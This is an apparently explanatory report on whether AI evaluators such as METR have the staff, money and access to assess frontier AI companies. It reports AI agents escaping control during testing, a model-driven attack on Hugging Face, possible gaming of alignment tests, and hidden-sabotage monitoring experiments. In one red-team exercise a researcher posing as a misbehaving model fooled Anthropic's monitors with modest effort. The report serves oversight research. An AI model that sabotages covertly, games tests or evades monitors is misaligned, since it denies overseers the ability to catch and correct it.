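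Outsiders cannot calculate what share of the models used only inside companies has been independently tested, because companies do not publish how many they have. It is easier to count the companies that allow testing. Four of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR test their most capable internal models for the Frontier Risk Report. None of the Chinese developers in the index took part. By autumn, only Anthropic and OpenAI had announced embedded evaluators.

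Including internal models can change estimates of how fast AI is developing. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument hard to defend.

### Staff and money

METR had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Business Insider article. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI might be developing too fast for people to control. These signatories, only some of the companies' employees, outnumbered METR's staff by 37 to 1.

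Embedding evaluators at AI companies would occupy most of METR's technical staff. METR has six people at Anthropic. Placing six at each of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report would take 24 of the 27 technical staff listed on METR's website, leaving three to run time-horizon tests, review risk reports and investigate incidents.

METR offers salaries of up to $503,000 and still struggles to hire. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but that a shortage of suitable people was holding it back. The $71 million METR announced in August would pay for 141 years of work at its top salary, before any other costs.

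The same sum would buy seven investigations at $10 million each. That price is an assumption, but a plausible one for months of work. At the rate METR used OpenAI's models in August, 40 working days of model time would cost $2.7 million, leaving $7.3 million for salaries, security and experiments such as retraining a model. Seven investigations would cover fewer than one in ten of the 80-plus occasions on which, according to California, OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. METR also raised the money for other work, and half of it would pay for only three investigations.

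METR would run short of people sooner. If each investigation took ten researchers six months, METR could run two at a time, leaving only seven of its technical staff for other work.

METR's funding has grown quickly, but more slowly than the industry's revenue. The $71 million is about four times what METR received through the Audacious Project 22 months earlier, or growth of about 2.2 times a year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year at the time of writing. The comparison is rough, because METR's commitments may cover several years and companies don't spend all their revenue on development. But revenue pays for computing power, and even at the 2025 rate, it would quickly pull further ahead of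 METR's funding.

The largest new source of money for evaluation is corporate rather than charitable. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their embedded evaluation work. That averages $200 million a year from each, nearly three times METR's $71 million. Outside evaluation could therefore grow much faster than philanthropy, but more of it would come from firms that do business with the companies they assess.

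Watchdogs could also get more from the staff they have. According to Founders Pledge, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, dozens of AI safety and governance organisations developed responses separately, duplicating effort and contradicting one another in public. Test results are also hard to reuse, because testers often fail to record test conditions and the same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. The EvalEval Coalition has written a common format for results, and Founders Pledge gave it $63,000 to build a public dashboard. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests, and at least one government unit uses it.

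### Is access or capacity the bottleneck?

After METR said in 2024 that it had not audited OpenAI or Anthropic, its staff acknowledged that they could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice. But at the time they considered companies' unwillingness to share models and information a bigger obstacle than their own lack of people. They pointed out that some useful work, such as having one employee observe a company from the inside, needed access but little labour.

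Companies have since granted some of that access, and METR's complaints have shifted to its lack of capacity. *The situation we are in* (Haggstrom, 2026) quotes Barnes calling METR and similar organisations "woefully under-resourced". METR was struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, respond to developers' safety claims and run all the evaluations that companies and governments were requesting. Barnes was also raising money and recruiting at the time, so she had a reason to stress the shortage, but the gaps in METR's time-horizon results also suggest one.

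The November assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that access still matters. With only about six months of one person's work, METR found a twofold speed-up that its own staff had not expected. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, now on METR's technical staff, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A much larger team working from public models would probably have missed the speed-up METR found. Lorica notes that METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

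Whether watchdogs are limited more by staff or by access now depends on the company. At Anthropic, METR could do more with more staff. At OpenAI, Apollo Research has six staff ready but is arguing about what they may see. xAI has announced no embedded evaluators, so extra staff could do little there beyond testing public products. For Chinese models with downloadable weights, the limits are almost entirely staff and time.

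More access and more staff would not solve a third problem, which is that evaluators do not yet know how to measure some of the dangers. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for telling whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

### Using AI to audit AI

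Using AI is the obvious way for a small staff to do more work. METR already relied on it to read the Hugging Face transcripts, though people had to check the results.

How much work a system like this saves depends on the share of real problems it catches and the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. When problems are rare, the false-alarm rate can matter more to a small watchdog than the detection rate. Suppose agents complete a million runs and try to sabotage something in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of the sabotage and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs would raise about 10,090 alarms, of which 90 would be real. At ten minutes per alarm, one person working full time would need 42 weeks to check them. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce that to four and a half weeks, though the monitor would still miss ten sabotage attempts.

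METR (2026) tested how well one model can monitor another. It gave agents a hidden second task to carry out alongside an ordinary one, and a monitoring model reviewed their actions for signs of it. Detection accuracy depended on how strong the monitor was relative to the agent. Companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a time, so a watchdog limited to public models might have to check a strong agent with a weaker monitor. METR (2025) sought scaling laws for monitors, which would help predict how well monitoring will work as models improve.

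A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The researcher planned the attacks in private notes, which correspond to a model's written reasoning. METR thinks the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had been able to read those notes. Automated auditing therefore also depends on models continuing to reason in writing.

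AI has been far less useful for deciding what to test, as Kinniment and colleagues found when they had models design evaluations. A watchdog can hand much of the reading to a model, but its staff still have to think of the tests.

Watchdogs should also measure any time they save from AI tools, because people judge it badly. In a randomised trial, METR (2025) found that experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The 19% figure is out of date because the tools dated from early 2025 and have improved greatly since, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to time the work.

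### Assessing companies on a schedule

METR's preferred remedy is to assess whole companies periodically. How well this works depends on how often the assessments happen. Just before a new report comes out, the evidence in the old one is as old as the interval between reports plus the time it takes to write one. If reports come out every six months and take two months to write, the evidence gets as old as eight months, and the formula gives a factor of 4. Quarterly reports that take a month to write would lower the factor to 2.

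In practice, the schedule has been slower for some companies. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered evidence up to 16 March, and METR's next large assessment covered only Anthropic. In early December, almost nine months later, the March evidence was still METR's latest on this scale for Google and Meta. Over that period, time horizons would have grown by a factor of about 4.5 at the faster rate and 2.5 at the slower one.

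Quarterly assessments look feasible, at least for narrow questions. If each one needed two and a half people for most of a quarter, as the one at Anthropic did, METR could cover four companies with ten people. Covering all nine companies in the AI Safety Index would take 22 or 23 people, most of METR's technical staff. But the Anthropic assessment dealt mainly with one question, the speed of research. Adding safeguards, security and the models' behaviour would multiply the work.

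### Making development wait

The other way to close the gap is to slow down the companies. If a developer waited to build or use a more capable model until outsiders had reported on the current one, the growth factor would stay at 1 no matter how long the report took.

This would slow development a great deal. An eleven-week assessment lasts about as long as the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the gap would have roughly doubled if Anthropic had waited for outsiders to finish assessing Opus 4.5 before continuing to develop Opus 4.6. Delaying only the public release would slow development less, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model behind most of it was never meant for release.

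Barnes thinks slowing down is justified, because getting the benefits of AI a little sooner matters much less than avoiding an irreversible mistake. Someone who thinks such a mistake is unlikely will put more weight on delayed medicines, lost income and the chance that less careful developers catch up. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety. But they decided when and how to do so, and a company that fears its rivals has little reason to wait for an outsider. Haggstrom therefore argues that polite requests will not be enough and calls for legislation and binding international agreements.

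Cotra's point about methods is also a problem for any rule of this kind. If nobody has agreed what evidence would show that a model is safe enough, the wait could end because the evaluators are satisfied or because others lose patience. Evaluators would also face far more pressure if each week of their work delayed a product worth billions of dollars.

Even without such a rule, companies may have to release products more slowly if there are too few researchers to test new models in time, as the Business Insider article suggested. So far, companies have released models without waiting for METR to measure them.

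### Reasons for optimism and pessimism

Optimists can argue that watchdogs do not need as many staff as the companies, because a few people with good access can answer an important question in a few months. Watchdogs now have far more access than METR had in its early tests of GPT-4. Small groups can also change what a large company does. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, found that Google's Gemini would try to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused direct requests for the same thing. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut the rate at which Gemini complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This account comes from Founders Pledge, which funds FAR.AI.

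Pessimists can reply that these successes depend on companies continuing to cooperate and on development not getting much faster. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic, and the supply of experienced evaluators cannot double every few months. Hiring can also move people between organizations without adding to their total number, as when Greenblatt went from Redwood Research to METR.

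On present evidence, the pessimists have the stronger case about the industry as a whole. The optimists' best examples come from a few American companies, while METR's coverage of new Chinese models was zero on the count above, and its broad findings about Google and Meta date from March. AI also seems to help developers more than watchdogs, because it is best at tasks with checkable answers, which include much of the work of improving a model. Designing a good test of that model takes judgement that AI still lacks. If models learn to do this well, a staff of 35 could test far more, but it would have to trust tests designed by the systems it was checking.
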